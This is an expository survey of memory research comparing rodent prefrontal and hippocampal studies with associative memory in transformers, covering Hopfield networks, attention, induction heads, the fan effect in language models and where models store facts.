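Prefrontal damage often leaves some kinds of memory intact in animals. *Neural circuitry for rat recognition memory* reports that rats with medial prefrontal damage could still recognise a familiar object and notice that an object had moved, but had trouble remembering which object had been in which place, or which of two objects they had seen first. As in people, the damage impaired recognition of single items less than memory for how and when things had occurred together.

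Even memory for objects in places doesn't always need the medial prefrontal cortex. *Ventral and Intermediate Hippocampus Are Required for Object-in-Place Recognition Memory in Mice* reports that 11 mice with this area silenced did as well on a two-object test as 13 mice whose prefrontal cortex worked normally. The impairments in rats come from tests with four objects. Prefrontal control may matter more when there are more combinations to confuse, but the studies also differ in species and methods.

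The type of cue also matters. Lee and Shin (2012), in *Medial prefrontal cortex is selectively involved in response selection using visual context*, trained rats to choose a response based on the visual background. Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex severely disrupted their choices, although they could still tell the backgrounds apart. Silencing it did not disrupt their choices when the cue was not visual.

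Two studies of rats on a slowly rotating platform reached opposite conclusions. The rats had to avoid a place where they would get a mild shock. That place stayed fixed in the room while the platform turned, so they had to remember it by landmarks in the room and ignore those on the platform.

In *Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex*, ten rats with permanent prefrontal damage learned the task as well as eight healthy rats and remembered it equally well a day later. The damaged rats' hippocampal activity still switched between representing positions in the room and positions on the platform. The researchers argue that the hippocampus and neighbouring regions can exercise this kind of control without the prefrontal cortex.

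The rats with prefrontal damage did show one problem when the shock moved to the opposite side. Both groups learned to avoid the new place during training. But all eight healthy rats did better at the start of the second day than at the start of the first, and only six of the ten rats with prefrontal damage did. The groups did not differ over the training as a whole, so this is modest evidence that prefrontal damage makes it harder to keep a new memory apart from an old one.

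By contrast, *Transient Inactivation of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex and Ventral Hippocampus* (Cernotova, Stuchlik and Svoboda, 2021) found that rats remembered the place poorly when their medial prefrontal cortex was temporarily silenced after training. Other areas may need time to take over, as in Goshen's experiment on mice, and permanent damage gives them that time. The rats with permanent damage also learned the task without a working prefrontal cortex, so they may never have relied on it.

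Silencing the prefrontal cortex can even help later learning. In an experiment by Gregory Peters and colleagues, which Pilly and colleagues describe, rats learned which smell led to a reward in each of eight pairs. They then learned a second set in the same room, where one smell from each old pair returned but now predicted the opposite outcome. Rats whose medial prefrontal cortex was silenced had more trouble learning the first set, but they then learned the second set more easily than rats whose prefrontal cortex had worked throughout.

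Pilly and colleagues reproduced this in a computer model in which the prefrontal cortex favours a separate group of dentate gyrus cells for each room. Without that influence, the first set also activates cells that belong to other rooms. When the influence returns, the room's own cells are linked less strongly to the first set, so it interferes less with the second.

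## Is attention in a transformer a form of associative memory?

Attention is a form of associative memory, because it searches a model's prompt by content and returns information linked to whatever matches best. It is how tokens affect one another in a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. One step of attention has the same formula as one step of recall in a modern version of the Hopfield network, a model of how connected neurons could complete a partial memory. This is the strongest formal argument for comparing language models with human memory. However, the formula describes only a single lookup, and it also fits systems whose recall is very different from a person's.

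### The Hopfield network

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) described a network that returns a whole item when given part of it. His example was a reference to a physics article. Given only "& Wannier, (1941)", an ideal memory would supply the other author, the journal and the page. Dehghani (2026) points out in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* that other researchers had already built associative networks. But Hopfield showed why such a network settles on an answer.

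The network consists of units that are either on (1) or off (−1). Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but 1 and −1 make the arithmetic simpler. To store a pattern, the network follows a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. The connection between two units goes up by 1 if they are in the same state in the pattern, and down by 1 if they are in opposite states:

w(i, j) = sum over stored patterns of x(i) · x(j)

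No unit connects to itself. During recall, each unit multiplies the state of every other unit by the strength of the connection between them and adds up the results. It switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative.

Suppose the network has stored (1, 1, −1, −1) and the cue is (1, −1, −1, −1), so the second unit is wrong. That unit receives 1 from each of the other three, a total of 3, which switches it on. The other units get inputs that keep them as they are, so one update restores the pattern:

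| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pattern | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cue | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Input from other units | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| After one update | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Hopfield defined a quantity called energy, which is low when the units' states fit the connections between them. It is 0 for this cue and −6 for the stored pattern. If connections are equally strong in both directions and units update one at a time, no update can raise the energy, so the network eventually stops changing.

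Suppose the network also stores (1, −1, 1, −1). The same cue is one unit away from each memory, and the second and third units both receive an input of 2, enough to switch either on. The network recalls the first memory if the second unit updates before the third, and the new memory otherwise. Hopfield's units update in random order, so both memories are equally likely to be recalled, much as the bus stop in the rain was equally likely to bring back Martin or Peter.

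In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five memories, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time when the cue had up to five wrong units. About 10% of runs from random starting points ended in stable states that matched no stored memory.

Storing more patterns causes more interference. In a network of 100 units, five memories were almost always stable, but when 15 were stored, only about half were recalled with fewer than five errors. Hopfield therefore put the limit at about 0.15 memories per unit. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky later calculated a limit of 0.138 for very large networks with random patterns. Adding too many memories makes all of them irretrievable, which does not happen in people. Hopfield addressed this by capping the strength of each connection, so that new memories gradually replace old ones.

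The limit is lower for patterns that resemble one another. ml-jku's *hopfield layers*, a web page by machine-learning researchers in Linz, Austria, shows this with pictures of characters from *The Simpsons*. A network for pictures of this size, 4,096 pixels each, could store about 570 random patterns, but recall was already poor with six of the pictures because they were too similar.

### From Hopfield networks to attention

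In the original Hopfield network, a memory's influence grows in proportion to its match with the current state, so many weak matches can together outweigh a strong one. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield reduced this problem in 2016 by making influence grow faster than the match. In 2017 Mete Demircigil and colleagues made it grow exponentially, so the number of random patterns a network can store grows exponentially with its number of units.

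Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended this to patterns made of any numbers, such as the activations in a language model. One step of recall in their network replaces the current state with a weighted average of the stored patterns:

new state = Σ weight(i) · pattern(i)

weight(i) = exp(β · match(i)) ÷ Σ exp(β · match(j))

The match is the dot product of the state and a stored pattern, calculated by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. A higher β gives more of the weight to the best match.

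A transformer does almost the same calculation. It uses learned matrices to compute three vectors for each token. The query is what the model compares with other tokens, the key is what it compares the query against, and the value is the information that the token passes on. An attention head matches the current token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, converts the matches into weights with softmax, and averages the values:

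output = Σ weight(i) · value(i)

weight(i) = exp(query · key(i) ÷ √d) ÷ Σ exp(query · key(j) ÷ √d)

Attention applies the Hopfield step with the query as the state, the keys as the stored patterns, and β set to 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in a key. It then multiplies the result by one more matrix, which converts keys into values.

Suppose a prompt reads "Martin's umbrella is red. Peter's is black. Martin's umbrella is", and an idealised attention head gives "red" a match score of 2 and "black" a score of 1. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so more than a quarter of the output comes from the wrong colour. If the scores are five times as large, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the output comes almost entirely from "red".

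These weights follow Nairne's rule for human recall, except that attention takes the exponential of each match first. Cue overload therefore affects attention too. If another key also scored 2, the weight on "red" would fall from 0.73 to 0.42. But Nairne's rule gives the chance of recalling one memory, whereas attention returns a blend of them all. Because the weights always add up to 1, a head returns some blend even when nothing in the prompt matches well, while a person may remember nothing when no memory matches the cue well.

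Dehghani notes that the match with the Hopfield step is exact only when the keys and values are both the stored patterns. Transformers normally learn separate values. Attention is then still a lookup by content, but it does not necessarily lower the network's energy. Separate values also let attention return something different that is linked to the cue, as a face can bring back a name, whereas a Hopfield network completes the cue itself.

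Ramsauer and colleagues proved that a single step is enough to recover a pattern that differs clearly from the others. To see whether attention works this way in practice, they examined BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and counted how many tokens made up 90% of each head's attention weight. In the lower layers, many heads typically spread that weight over more than half of the tokens. Some in the middle layers concentrated it on no more than one in 32. These more selective heads behave somewhat like a memory that retrieves a few items, but a head that averages over half a text is closer to summarising it. BERT is small and old, so the proportions may differ in current models.

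### The same equation in the weights

The keys and values in attention come from the prompt. Researchers also describe a transformer's weights as an associative memory, using an older and simpler equation:

W = Σ value · keyᵀ

Each term is a grid of numbers made by multiplying every entry of a value by every entry of its key, and W is the sum of these grids. Multiplying W by a key retrieves its value. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the key stands for "The United Nations headquarters is located in" and the value for "New York City".

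If all keys have length 1 and the dot product of any two is 0, W returns exactly the right value. But suppose W also stores that UNESCO's headquarters are in Paris, and the keys for UNESCO and the United Nations have a dot product of 0.6. The key for the United Nations then returns the vector for New York plus 0.6 times the vector for Paris. Unlike a Hopfield network, this linear memory can't settle on one answer, so later parts of the model have to separate the two.

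Wang and colleagues describe two parts of a transformer as associative memory: the attention matrices that produce and pass on values, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They compared two training algorithms, Adam and the newer Muon, on a model with 160 million weights. Using Muon instead of Adam for both parts and for the query and key matrices reduced the prediction error from 3.92 to 3.57. Using Muon only for the supposed memory weights reduced it to 3.59, while using it only for queries and keys reduced it to 3.89.

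They explain this by showing that Muon strengthens rare associations more evenly. The result fits the idea that these weights store associations, but the evidence is indirect because it shows where a training method helps, not what the weights contain. *The AI Hippocampus* describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained a two-layer transformer on artificial text and found learned associations in the output matrix of its attention block. Whether large models store facts this way is a separate question.

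*GatedFWA* (Liu, Bai and Bouganis, 2025) shows that the equation's sum of keys and values also describes softmax attention if each key is replaced with an expanded version and the result is rescaled.

The key-value description also covers networks that nobody designed as memories. Gershman and colleagues describe a proof by Kazuki Irie and others about linear layers, which multiply their input by a grid of weights. After standard training, the output of such a layer equals its output before training plus a weighted sum of the error signals from every training step. The weight on each error signal is the match between the current input and the input at that step. The training inputs are therefore keys, and the error signals are values. Since nearly every modern neural network contains such layers, calling a network a key-value memory does little to show that it resembles a brain.

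### Do brains separate keys from values?

Gershman and colleagues claim more specifically that the brain, too, uses one representation (the key) to find a memory and another for its content. They argue that the two jobs need different information. A good key for the meeting with Martin would emphasise what set it apart from the meeting with Peter, while a faithful memory of it would also include the rain and the bus stop, which were common to both meetings.

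When a very small model was trained to report which of two classes an item belonged to, the keys for the two classes moved far apart, and the values moved towards the content the model had to report.

Gershman and colleagues propose that the hippocampus stores the keys and the neocortex stores the values. Their proposal is close to hippocampal indexing theory, but they add that the brain adjusts keys to make memories easier to tell apart, and that people cannot report what the keys contain. They use the proposal to explain several puzzles about memory.

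People often know that they know something before they can recall it. Lynne Reder found that people took less time to judge whether they could answer a trivia question than to answer it. In other experiments, making a cue more familiar increased people's feeling of knowing the answer without improving their recall. If the brain first compares a question with keys, it can find a match without retrieving the value.

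Norman and O'Reilly's model can also explain this, but it uses a familiarity signal from the cortex. Damage to the hippocampus should spare that signal but weaken a signal that depends on keys in the hippocampus.

As people learned routes that shared a stretch, their hippocampal activity for that stretch came to differ more between the routes. Eventually the activity was less similar for places the routes shared than for places they did not. This would not happen if memory stored only faithful copies, but it might if memory used keys that change to prevent confusion.

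The theory also explains most forgetting as a failure to find the right key. Richard Shiffrin asked people to recall the list before the one they had just seen. Their performance depended on the length of that earlier list but not on the length of the later one, so the later words had apparently not pushed the earlier ones out. Sam Berens and colleagues found that people became less likely over time to recall where a word had appeared, but the locations they did recall were as accurate as before.

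Gershman and colleagues used a simulation to show how a network could forget a task without losing the information it had learned. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then to tell T-shirts from trousers, and its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% to about 9%. They then rewrote the weights as keys and values, one pair for each training step, and amplified the pairs from the digit task. The network could classify digits again without retraining, so the information was still there. However, the researchers had to select the right pairs themselves, so the simulation does not show that a cue the network might receive could retrieve the information.

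It is less clear how neurons would do all this. One proposal is that astrocytes, cells that support neurons and influence their connections, help compute the match between a query and the keys. A model called Vector-HaSH uses fixed patterns of activity as addresses for memories in the cortex. Its recall worsens gradually as memories accumulate, without the sudden collapse of a Hopfield network. Gershman and colleagues call the links between these ideas and the brain "speculative". They suggest testing whether the changes caused by overlapping routes can be reversed, as their theory predicts.

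### A transformer that resembles the hippocampus

In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) took a more mathematical approach. They started with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, an existing model of the hippocampus and the nearby entorhinal cortex, which learns to predict what an animal will see as it moves. For example, the animal sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and then west. To predict the cat, the model must have learned that these four moves lead back to the start.

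One part of the model keeps track of location, and another links each location to what the animal saw there. The links form through a Hebbian rule, and the model retrieves them with a version of the Hopfield network. Whittington and colleagues showed that one step of this retrieval is a sum of stored memories, each weighted by its match to the query, which is attention without the softmax. The original model repeats this step and applies a function after each repetition. To get their result, they considered only one step, left out the function, and assumed that all memories are equally easy to retrieve.

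They then built a transformer along the same lines, with three changes:

- Queries and keys depend only on location, and values only on what the animal sees.
- The model can draw only on what it has already seen, and its query is always the current location.
- The model learns how each movement changes its code for location, whereas transformers at the time usually had fixed codes for a token's position.

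After training, parts of the location code resembled grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves. The units that computed the attention weights resembled place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire in particular places. In a new environment, these units switched to unrelated places. Real place cells switch less randomly because their new locations partly depend on grid cells, and the researchers suggest extra cells that could account for this.

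Whittington and colleagues base their case on the mathematical link between the two models rather than on this resemblance, since many kinds of network can produce similar cells. But the link is between a modified transformer and one theory of the hippocampus, so any mistakes in the theory carry over to the comparison. We can also infer little from it about ordinary language models, whose keys depend on the words as well as their positions. Whittington and colleagues point out that people with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, and suggest that attention in language might correspond to short-term memory in the cortex instead.

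### What the shared equations leave open

When two systems follow the same equation, a proof about one also holds for the other. Similar memories blend in a modern Hopfield network, for example, so similar keys will blend in an attention head. But the equation does not specify what the keys and values are. They could be tokens still in the prompt, facts in a model's weights or the errors from every training step.

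Modern Hopfield networks also need more storage as memories accumulate. A classical Hopfield network adds all its memories into one fixed set of connections, but a modern one stores each pattern separately. In the version that Whittington and colleagues consider, every new memory needs another neuron, so the number of memories grows only linearly with the number of neurons, even though the theoretical capacity is exponential.

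The equation also describes only retrieval, not learning. In Hopfield's network, storing a pattern changes the connections. When a transformer processes a new token, it adds a key and a value, but its weights stay the same. The matrices that produce useful keys come from earlier training on huge amounts of text. Even if the brain retrieved memories with the same formula, it could store them differently.

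Repeating the retrieval step can also change the result. Suppose the weights of 0.73 and 0.27 from the umbrella example belong to two unrelated memories of equal length in a modern Hopfield network. If β times a memory's match with itself is 5, repeating the step raises the larger weight to 0.91, then 0.98, then 0.99, so the network settles on one memory. If the product is 1, the larger weight falls to 0.61, then 0.56, and approaches 0.5, an even mixture. A transformer takes one step and passes the blend to its next layer, which has different parameters.

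Some researchers see the whole transformer as settling. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes research that treats attention and feed-forward layers as steps towards the minimum of a single energy function. Dehghani objects that a standard transformer has a limited number of different layers and does not usually repeat one process until the result stops changing. Later layers may still sharpen a blend, but the Hopfield proof does not guarantee that they will.

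It is also uncertain whether brains settle in this way. Hopfield's proof requires connections that are equally strong in both directions, while real synapses send signals one way. He tested networks of 30 units with random connections that did not meet this condition. They usually still reached a stable state, but sometimes alternated between two states or wandered among similar ones. Dehghani suggests testing this by disturbing activity in brain circuits and measuring whether it returns to the same patterns.

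## Does a language model search its prompt the way people recall a list?

Language models search their prompts only partly the way people recall a list. When a word appears for a second time in a prompt, many models are more likely to predict the word that followed it the first time, much as people who have just recalled one word from a list often recall the next one. But people also tend to move to other nearby words, including earlier ones, which the models researchers have tested rarely do.

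### How an induction head works

Much of this behaviour comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Suppose a prompt contains the unrelated words A B C D, then some other text, then B again. Nothing in the model's training links B with C, so the model can predict C only from the earlier B C in the prompt.

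This takes two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information from each token to the next, so the activations for C include the fact that B came just before it. When B appears again, the induction head in the later layer searches for a token that had B before it. C matches, so the head copies C and makes it more likely as the next token.

Small transformers can learn a second method. Here the earlier head matches the new B with the first B and retrieves the first B's position, 2. The later head then attends to the token at position 3 and copies C.

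The second method resembles the temporal context model, in which recalling a word brings back the context in which the person studied it, and that context cues the next word. Ji-An and colleagues made the comparison exact by rewriting CMR, an extension of that model, as a two-layer attention circuit. CMR's item-to-context matrix corresponds to the earlier head, and its context-to-item matrix to the induction head. Both matrices are sums of keys and values, so retrieving from them is attention without the softmax.

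One remaining difference is that CMR's temporal context is a mixture of recent words, while a transformer's code for a position normally doesn't depend on the earlier words. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deeper transformers might build a similar running mixture in their activations, but did not test this.

### A smooth curve inside attention heads

To test whether language models behave like CMR, Ji-An and colleagues gave them a list of 100 common English words in random order, followed by the same list again. For each word in the second copy, they recorded every head's attention scores for the words up to five places before or after its first appearance. In many induction heads, the scores were highest for the word right after that first appearance, lower for words further away, and higher for later words than for earlier ones, as in human recall.

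They then fitted both CMR and a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with the same number of adjustable settings to each head's curve. They used 12 models, from GPT-2 to a version of Pythia with 12 billion weights. For the strongest induction heads, CMR's average error was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with about 1.0 for the Gaussian.

This gap may overstate how well CMR did. Ji-An and colleagues divided each error by the variance of the scores. If they meant the variance across lags, a flat line would have an error of 1, so the Gaussian did little better. A narrow Gaussian should be able to match a single peak, so its poor fit is surprising.

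CMR can also fit a head well when the head's curve doesn't look human. With some settings, CMR recalls a list in perfect order, and it fitted a GPT-2 head whose scores peaked at the earlier copy of the current word. The settings that fitted the heads are better evidence of a similarity to human recall than the fit itself, because they were in a similar range to those that fit human recall.

Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether models need these heads for in-context learning, the ability to use information in a prompt without changing the weights. They measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th. In most models, removing the 10% of heads most like CMR reduced this improvement more than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

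They point out that other heads may compensate when some are removed, and that the CMR-like heads may help for reasons unrelated to the shape of their curves. The Pythia models also made little use of the earlier text before any heads were removed, so removing them could disrupt less.

### A single spike in the output

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured the whole model's predictions, which the scores inside one attention head don't show. They gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle of the list and recorded the probability the models assigned to each listed word coming next. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders because "sky" may be likely after "blue" wherever it is on the list.

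They tested Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. Five of the eight curves had a clear peak at the next word but, unlike the human curve, no similar rise at the words around it. Base Mistral tended to repeat the current word instead, and both Llama curves were nearly flat.

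Most of the peaks were low. If a model spread its predictions evenly over the list, each word would get 0.2%. The table shows the probability of the next word in the base versions, before and after the researchers removed 100 heads:

| Base model | All heads intact | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random other heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 7.1% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| Qwen | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
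| Llama | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

In Qwen and Mistral, removing induction heads lowered the probability, while removing other heads raised it. The contrast was larger in the instruction-tuned Mistral, where the probability was 1.4% after removing induction heads and 6.9% after removing other heads. In the base Gemma, removing 100 heads of either kind nearly eliminated the peak, but removing only 30 reduced the probability to 0.2% for induction heads and 2.2% for other heads.

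The group's laboratory at Indiana University attributes the forward bias to a small set of heads in later layers. But in these models, removing induction heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers shrank the peak less than removing the same number from across all layers. The heads that matter therefore seem more widely spread.

### Why both results can hold

Ji-An and colleagues analysed attention scores before the softmax, which converts scores into weights and greatly exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose a head gives the next word a score of 10, the word after that 6, and the previous word 5. If these were the only three words, their weights would be 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. The scores fall off gradually, as human recall does, but nearly all the weight goes to the next word. Ji-An and colleagues note that raw attention scores have a different scale from human recall.

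The output also depends on many heads and on the feed-forward layers, and some of these may counteract the induction heads. That would explain why removing other heads often made the peak higher.

The prompt also affects recall, since a single repeated word is weak evidence that the rest of the list will follow. Bajaj and colleagues gave models ten lists of 14 letters, each of the first nine followed by an exact copy, and had them copy the tenth. The instruction-tuned Llama, whose curve had been nearly flat, now moved from one letter to the next with a probability of 0.98. That probability fell to 0.28 without 50 of its induction heads, but only to 0.90 without 50 other heads. Llama could therefore retrieve the next item well when the prompt made the task clear. Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn this task.

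People and models also have different tasks in these experiments. In ordinary text, the word that followed a phrase once often follows it again, so training rewards a model for predicting that word. In free recall, any word from the list is a correct answer. A fairer comparison would reward models for recalling the words in any order. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) does this by training GPT-2 and a small Llama model on lists whose correct answers appear in shuffled order.

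### Telling similar episodes apart

A word that appears several times in a prompt is an ambiguous cue, like the bus stop where the woman had met both Martin and Peter. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second cue helps models choose between the occurrences. They placed five three-word "episodes" in a long random text, 200 words apart. All five had the same middle word, but their first and last words were unique. For example, if the episodes included "B A H", "C A F" and "X A M", with each letter standing for a word, the prompt might end with "X A", and the right answer would be M.

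All four transformers usually gave the right word a higher probability than the last words of the other episodes. But the other words often had smaller peaks in probability, which suggests interference from the shared middle word. Removing induction heads often made the right word stand out less. The models can therefore combine two cues to single out an episode, as Nairne's account of human recall would require, but they do so imperfectly.

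The researchers also tested models that work partly or entirely without attention. Mamba, for example, compresses everything it has read into a running state of fixed size, which seems closer to temporal context than attention is. But when a word recurred, Mamba also favoured the word that had followed it earlier, so a running state is evidently not enough to produce the two-sided curve of human recall.

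An episode's place in the prompt also mattered. Models often use information from the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information from the middle, and people also recall the beginning and end of a list best. Bajaj and colleagues report in their summary that retrieval was weakest for episodes in the middle, but in their detailed results they mostly describe an advantage for the latest episodes, at least in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and one of the models with a running state. In a related test with one word repeated throughout the prompt, Mistral favoured late occurrences, while a version of Mamba called Falcon-Mamba favoured early ones.

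The causes of these effects are uncertain. Many attention heads put spare attention on the first few tokens, which could favour the beginning of a prompt, but this can't explain the same bias in Mamba, which has no attention heads. *Lost in the Middle* argues that weak recall of the middle results from the demands of the retrieval tasks.

Distance within a prompt doesn't always affect a model the way elapsed time affects a person. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compared how people and models respond to repeated words. People classified a word as living or nonliving faster if they had seen it before, and this benefit shrank as the gap between the two appearances grew. The size of the gap also changed the effect of repetition in instruction-tuned models, but not in base models. Repetition made some instruction-tuned models perform worse, which never happened in people, although the human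 experiment used only ten words.

### When one cue belongs to many facts

In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson taught people facts such as "The doctor is in the park" and then asked whether they had studied particular facts. People took longer to answer when the person or place appeared in more of the facts they had learned. Psychologists call this slowdown the fan effect, and a word's fan is the number of learned facts that include it.

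Anderson's later theory explains the effect by weaker links between cues and facts:

link strength = S − ln(fan)

S is the greatest strength a link can have. A doctor who appears in two facts is linked to each with strength S − 0.69, while a doctor who appears in 20 facts is linked to each with strength S − 3.0.

A language model does the same amount of computing for "yes" as for "no", so its response times are little use for testing this. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, used probabilities instead. They gave two open models, Mistral and SOLAR, a list of 26 facts arranged as in Anderson's experiment and asked whether a particular person was present in or absent from a place.

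When the fact was not on the list, both models assigned a lower probability to the correct answer, "absent", if the person appeared in more of the listed facts. The number of facts about the place had a weaker effect in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR. When the fact was on the list, the researchers found no significant fan effect.

Roberts and colleagues compare this to searching a pack of cards. Someone who finds the card is certain it was there, but someone who doesn't may wonder whether they overlooked it. The researchers left low-probability answers out of their analysis, and they say it is unclear whether the effect is large enough to cause mistakes.

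Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found that a language model can search its prompt the way people recall a list. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 980 pairs of made-up objects and locations, with each word appearing in one to 20 pairs. They then tested it on these pairs and on 980 new combinations of the same words, and repeated the experiment five times with new words. GPT-4.1 recognised 97% of the studied pairs when each word appeared only once and 99% when each appeared 20 times. The share of new combinations it wrongly accepted rose from 17% to 53% over the same range.

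Cao and colleagues think this pattern fits Anderson's theory. But the formula alone predicts weaker support for the studied facts, whereas GPT-4.1's support for them grew slightly, probably because every studied pair was still in the prompt and the model could find an exact match. A new combination of two familiar words had no exact match, but each word had up to 20 partial matches.

False alarms also rose from 13% early in the test to 65% near the end, as the prompt filled with test questions. Some apparent forgetting in a model may therefore be growing confusion among items that are still available.

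### Learning a new pair of words

Repeatedly seeing two things together also changes how people's brains represent them. According to one theory, the brain's patterns for two moderately similar things become less alike, while patterns for very similar or very different things stay the same or become more alike. In an earlier experiment, people repeatedly saw pairs of pictures, and there was evidence that patterns in the dentate gyrus became less alike in this way.

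In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) looked for the same pattern in six models with 1 to 9 billion weights. They repeated a pair of tokens many times in a prompt and compared the model's activations for the two tokens before and after the repetitions. The models learned to predict the second token from the first with 90 to 100% accuracy.

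Once accuracy was stable, the activations for moderately similar pairs had become less alike, those for dissimilar pairs had become more alike, and those for very similar pairs had barely changed on average. But very similar pairs moved apart if the second token also resembled many other tokens in the model's vocabulary, and otherwise changed little or moved closer together. The U-shaped curve the theory predicts may therefore come partly from averaging.

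The comparison with the dentate gyrus is also loose because the researchers mainly analysed the last layer, where activations determine the next token. As the pair repeats, each token's activations come to predict the other token. This could change how similar the two tokens' activations are, even without a process that keeps memories separate.

Accuracy also began to fall after about 40 repetitions in Llama 2 and 3,000 in Mistral, even though the prompt was still within the models' limits. Kolling and colleagues do not know why.

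### Larger models

Apart from GPT-4.1, most of the models in these experiments are small and several years old, and Bajaj and colleagues warn that larger ones may give different results. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including the much larger GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks did not measure whether recalling one word leads to recalling its neighbours, so they don't show whether larger models have a more human curve.

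Language models remember what is in a prompt much better than people remember a list. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model could repeat 20, the longest list in the test. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memory usually made little difference.

Wang and colleagues then had the models write up to four short notes and answer from those alone. This made their scores more like people's but did not make their mistakes more human. When people got one digit wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 94% for models working from notes and 56% for models that could see the digits but were told to imitate human memory.

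## Does knowledge in a model's weights need the right cue?

Knowledge in a model's weights often needs the right cue. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested in early 2026 could supply almost any missing name or date when given the Wikipedia passage around it. But they could not reliably answer plain questions about a quarter to a third of the same facts. Reusing the passage's wording in the questions made no measurable difference, which suggests that a good cue does more than resemble the training text.

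### From the question to the answer

A model should complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Researchers call Beats Music the subject and ownership the relation. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 facts of this kind in each of two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They switched off parts of the computation and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They describe three steps:

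1. Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the activations for its last token. For "Iron Man", these activations came to favour words such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads use the relation to pick out the right piece of information about the subject.

Preventing the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the relation reduced it by 35 to 45%, and the effect was greatest in somewhat earlier layers.

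In this example the subject is the main cue. A token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so the model retrieves information about Beats Music without using "is owned by". It then uses the relation to select from that information.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to find where a model stores a fact. They add random noise to the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore the original activations in a few layers and see how far the answer recovers. In one example, noise reduced the probability the model gave to "Seattle" as the Space Needle's location from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring early feed-forward layers helped most on average, so Meng and colleagues designed ROME, a method that edits the weights of one such layer to change the answer.

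*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing barely predicts how well an edit will work, although researchers often treat a successful edit as confirmation that they have found the fact. The study tested 652 facts in GPT-J. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best on facts that causal tracing locates in the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Edits achieved 99% of the largest possible change there, and over 96% in every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and the tracing results added only 0.1%.

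A successful edit doesn't show where a model stores a fact. An edit can work anywhere on the way to the answer, because later layers use whatever signal reaches them.

The location also seems to vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. Their methods gave partly conflicting results. Restoring Qwen's early attention layers brought answers back, but corrupting the same layers did little harm. The researchers confirmed the layers' importance only when they blocked their output completely.

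A transformer may be able to hold facts about a subject in the subject's embedding, the vector that first represents it in the network, so that the feed-forward layers don't need to store them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes this alternative to the usual account, in which feed-forward layers store facts as a linear associative memory. A person's embedding might combine their birthplace, job and native language, and the feed-forward layer would pass on only the one specified by the relation.

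Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer on invented facts, froze its feed-forward layer and fitted new embeddings for a different set of facts. The frozen layer handled the new facts without retraining, so it had learned to select and was not storing the old ones. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) shows that feed-forward layers can also be built to store facts, as in the usual account, and gives conditions under which swapping in a layer with different facts changes a transformer's answers to match. A correct answer alone therefore can't show which arrangement a model uses.

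### Stored but out of reach

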